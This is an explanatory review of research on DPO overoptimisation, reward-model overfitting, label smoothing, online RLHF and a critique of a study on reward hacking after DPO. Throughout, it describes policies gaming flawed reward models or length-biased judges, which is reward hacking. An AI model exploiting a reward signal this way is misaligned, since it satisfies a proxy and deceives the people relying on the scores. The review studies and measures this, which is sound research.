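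When DPO trains a language model, it often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. This is partly because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so almost any later change to the model makes those responses less likely. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only when the drop became large.

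Liu and colleagues propose adding an imitation loss to DPO, usually on the chosen responses. In their example, the added loss rules out the policy that writes the worst response half the time. They argue that changing $\beta$ can't have the same effect, because it changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. When they added the imitation loss to the training recipes of two released chat models, the probability of the chosen responses fell less, and the models scored higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval than with DPO alone.

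### Decline before the first epoch ends

In their main experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which apply different losses to the same margin. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up.

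| Method | Loss | Push at $\Delta = 0$ | Push at $\Delta = 0.5$ | Push at $\Delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(\Delta - 1)^2$ | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - \Delta)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, and IPO pulls margins back down when they exceed its target. If endlessly growing margins were the only cause of overoptimisation, neither method should overoptimise.

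For each method and model size, the team tried seven values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ gives the policy what they call a wider KL budget. They trained every model for one epoch and saved several checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries.

DPO, IPO and SLiC all overoptimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. IPO was less prone to this and stayed closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, while SLiC behaved much like DPO. So limiting the margin seems to help, but it doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

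With wide KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 pairs, though the true peak could have come somewhat earlier or later because the team tested only a few checkpoints. Win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. No model had seen any pair twice, so repetition can't have caused the decline. A second epoch could push a policy further past its peak, but a low $\beta$ can do that within the first.

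The smallest model performed worst, moving much further from the reference model at the same settings and beginning to overoptimise almost immediately. A smaller test with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH dialogues showed a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC, so the problem isn't confined to Pythia or to summaries.

### The fitted curve and the stopping point

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues, $R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. They used the win rate judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far out.

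The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't favour this formula over the quadratic in $d$. A developer also can't use the fit to predict where a new model will peak, because $a$ and $b$ have to come from models that have already been trained and judged.

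The usual training measurements don't reveal the peak either. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and it appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no more useful. Developers therefore need to choose the stopping point by testing the model's own answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

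### Length regularisation moved the peak

Longer summaries do not seem to fully explain why the policies got worse, because a length penalty did not fix the problem. Rafailov and colleagues tested length-regularised DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It raised length-corrected win rates, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. They suggest the penalty may even have made the overoptimisation worse. At small KL divergences, the regularised model also did worse than ordinary DPO.

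Length is therefore only one of the features that a policy can exploit. The experiment doesn't identify the others. To find them, the team could have measured features such as copying, invented details and formatting on each side of the peak.

They also measured how well length predicted the implicit rewards of a model's own summaries. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns simple features first. Under a tight budget, a policy can still write summaries of nearly normal length even when its implicit reward depends mostly on length, because the policy has barely changed.

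### Zephyr improved over three epochs

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B to chat without human labels. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues, they ran DPO on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the pairs harder.

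Tunstall and colleagues found that their model ranked every training pair correctly after one epoch of DPO. They called this strong overfitting and were surprised that more training still improved the model's chat scores.

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Followed by one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Followed by three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

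The gain of 4.5 points on AlpacaEval between one and three epochs of DPO training is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors are between 1.0 and 1.5 points. Nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark came after the first epoch. The extra epochs helped only if supervised fine-tuning had been short, and they made the model worse if it had lasted more than one epoch.

Neither benchmark controlled for length. GPT-4 gave the MT-Bench scores, and AlpacaEval at that time reported raw win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Tunstall and colleagues name GPT-4's bias towards verbose answers as a limitation, but they don't report how long their models' answers were after each epoch. Longer answers could therefore explain some or all of the gain from the second and third epochs.

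One of their examples shows why this is hard to settle without measuring it. Asked how much a company spent if it invested $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next, the fine-tuned model gave a wrong total in one sentence. After DPO, the model's answer was longer because it worked through both years, and it gave the right total, $12,000.

Later results don't settle the question either. In the DICE experiments, correcting for length slightly raised the released Zephyr model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, so length wasn't inflating that score. But the score compares Zephyr with GPT-4 Turbo, not with itself after one epoch.

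### Why the two results can both be right

The number of epochs is a poor measure of how far training has gone. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 128, so one epoch was about 720 updates. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with the same peak learning rate but batches of 32, so three epochs came to about 6,000 updates, and the model still improved. The number of updates isn't a reliable guide either, because the two studies used different models, optimisers and data.

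KL divergence would be a better basis for comparison, but the Zephyr paper doesn't report it. The published results fit two explanations. With $\beta = 0.1$ and varied chat prompts, Zephyr may not have reached its peak after three epochs, or its true quality may have already peaked while a judge biased toward long answers kept raising its score.

A better experiment would test the checkpoint from each epoch at equal response length and record how far each had moved from the starting model. It would also include a model trained for one epoch on three times as many pairs, which would make as many updates as the three-epoch model without repeating any data. If both models declined, the cause would be too much optimisation, and if only the three-epoch model declined, the cause would be repetition.

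Developers can also get more out of existing responses by pairing them differently. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B made their model worse. The same kind of answers were still useful in preference training, where the team paired them with worse responses.

### Reward models after the first epoch

Repetition has a clearer effect on a separate reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH prompts. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. With ordinary training, the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two epochs. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, had reported the same problem.

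Zhu and colleagues blame comparisons that are too rare to be reliable. In their example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times and 1 with 3 only once. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, training to convergence would raise its learned reward above that of response 1 without limit, and a policy that maximised the learned reward would always choose response 3.

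A single gradient step from equal rewards avoids this mistake because it changes each reward in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. Response 1 would typically win about 731 of its thousand comparisons with response 2 and lose 269, and it also loses its one comparison with response 3. Its net score is +461, while response 3's is +1. Early stopping works here because one step can't change a response's reward much when it has few comparisons.

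This may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw no change in the gold score when they trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one. In the earlier table, the loss on new labels became much worse while the ranking stayed correct. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the ranking, so overconfidence alone wouldn't affect it. In PPO, the size of the reward also matters, because it is weighed against the KL penalty. If a rare label is wrong, as in the example with three responses, extra epochs can eventually change the ranking too.

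### Smoothing one label

The remedy from Zhu and colleagues replaces hard labels with softer ones as training goes on. After each epoch, it mixes the label $y$ with the reward model's own prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1 - w)\,y_{\text{old}} + w\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now the reward model's margin and $w$ was 0.7 in the language experiments. In the earlier example, the label for A starts at 1, and the model predicts 62% after the first pass. The new label is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.62 = 0.74$. The next pass therefore pulls the prediction towards 74% instead of 100%.

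| Passes | Margin with the hard label | Margin with smoothing | Smoothed label after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The smoothed margin settles near 0.65, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 66%. Smoothing has little effect on well-supported comparisons. For example, if A won 73 of 100 judgements and the model predicted 73% after the first epoch, mixing in that prediction would leave the average label at 0.73.

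With smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling until training converged. For each kind of reward model, Zhu and colleagues then took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The true reward declined within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one, so stopping the ordinary reward model's training early wasn't enough to prevent overoptimisation.

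However, the method can weaken correct labels if the model's early predictions are biased. Suppose a labeller correctly preferred a short answer, but a length-biased reward model gives that answer only a 30% chance of winning after the first epoch. The new label is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$, which turns useful evidence against the length bias into a near tie. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to random variation in the labels but acknowledge that bias may also contribute. Their experiments used simulated labels and didn't measure length, so they don't show whether smoothing preserves such a bias.

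### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses instead of reusing old ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for doing this, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 comparisons. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preference labels in place of human labellers.

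- Offline RLHF collects all the comparisons on responses from the starting model, then trains a reward model and a policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 comparisons at a time. After each round, it retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the comparisons so far, and the new policy writes the responses for the next round.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 comparisons.

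"Offline" here means that the set of labelled comparisons is fixed. The policy still generates new responses during training and the reward model scores them, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset uses only recorded responses.

Periodic RLHF reuses its oldest labels in every round. Unlike running more epochs, it restarts from the original models each time, so overconfidence doesn't build up across rounds. Each round also trains the reward model on new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. The drawback is having to retrain the models every round.

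Both periodic and online RLHF achieved much higher win rates than offline RLHF for the same number of comparisons. A fourth method, which adds a measure of uncertainty to online RLHF, had the largest gain. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and requests a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model's final layers disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold reduction therefore comes from choosing informative pairs as well as using fresh ones. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

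Fresh labels alone didn't make training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In their own method, the policy learns from each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, the two responses get training signals of +0.3 and −0.3. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse. Adding 0.05, for example, would change these signals to +0.35 and −0.25. Like the imitation loss that Liu and colleagues add to DPO, this gives some extra support to responses in the training data.

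The comparison doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the simulated labeller also judged the final models and the paper mentions no control for length. If the labeller overrated long answers, the methods that learned its preferences fastest would also have learned this bias fastest. The results are good evidence that fresh comparisons help a policy satisfy a given judge, but they don't show that people would see the same improvement.

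### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Many developers train on fixed preference data first and then continue with reinforcement learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a high $\beta$ in the first stage leaves the policy more exposed to errors in a reward model later, even though it keeps the policy close to the reference model.

They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each model further on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. The true score was the share of correct answers. To measure hacking, they divided each score by its starting value, subtracted the true score from the reward-model score, and added up the positive differences over the run.

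| $\beta$ in DPO | Accumulated hacking score | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The hacking score rises with $\beta$ across the three results, but three numbers in random order would increase by chance one time in six, so the ordering can't justify the paper's claim of $p < 0.05$. The paper also reports no repeated runs. Its power-law curve has three adjustable parameters and passes exactly through the three points. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this fit is not strong evidence for a power law.

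The design also changed two things at once, because the penalty for moving away from the DPO model in the online stage was also proportional to $\beta$. The most cautious DPO model therefore had a penalty coefficient almost eight times that of the least cautious one, before an adjustment for how far each policy had moved. Any difference in hacking could come from the DPO stage, the online stage or both.

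The hacking score is also hard to trust. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the reward-model score minus the true score fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would become a true score of about 3 million. The negative value would then reflect an improvement in mathematics, which would be left out of the hacking score because only positive differences count. The paper interprets the negative differences as a sign that the reward models overestimated true performance, but by its own definition they mean that the true score had grown more than the reward-model score.

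The proposed mechanism has little support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ reduces the policy's entropy (how varied its output is), and that a less varied policy finds the reward models' errors faster. But the entropies after DPO were nearly equal, at about 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-$\beta$ policy's entropy rose slightly during online training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other policies, although the paper concludes that low entropy pushes responses away from that data.

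Even the proof points the other way. The paper sets out to show that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the derivation in its appendix ends with

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[r]}{\beta^2} \ge 0,$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $r$ is the implicit reward. This means that entropy rises with $\beta$ or stays the same. The derivation also leaves out a term for the reference model's own probabilities, and with that term included, entropy can move in either direction. If the reference model writes one answer 90% of the time and the reward favours the other, a lower $\beta$ first makes the policy more varied and then less.

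The claim could still be true, because a policy that has learned little from its preference data may have more to gain from exploiting a reward model. To test it, researchers would have to vary $\beta$ only in the DPO stage, use the same online penalty for every model, and repeat each run with several seeds. They should also report the reward and the accuracy separately, without dividing either by its starting value.
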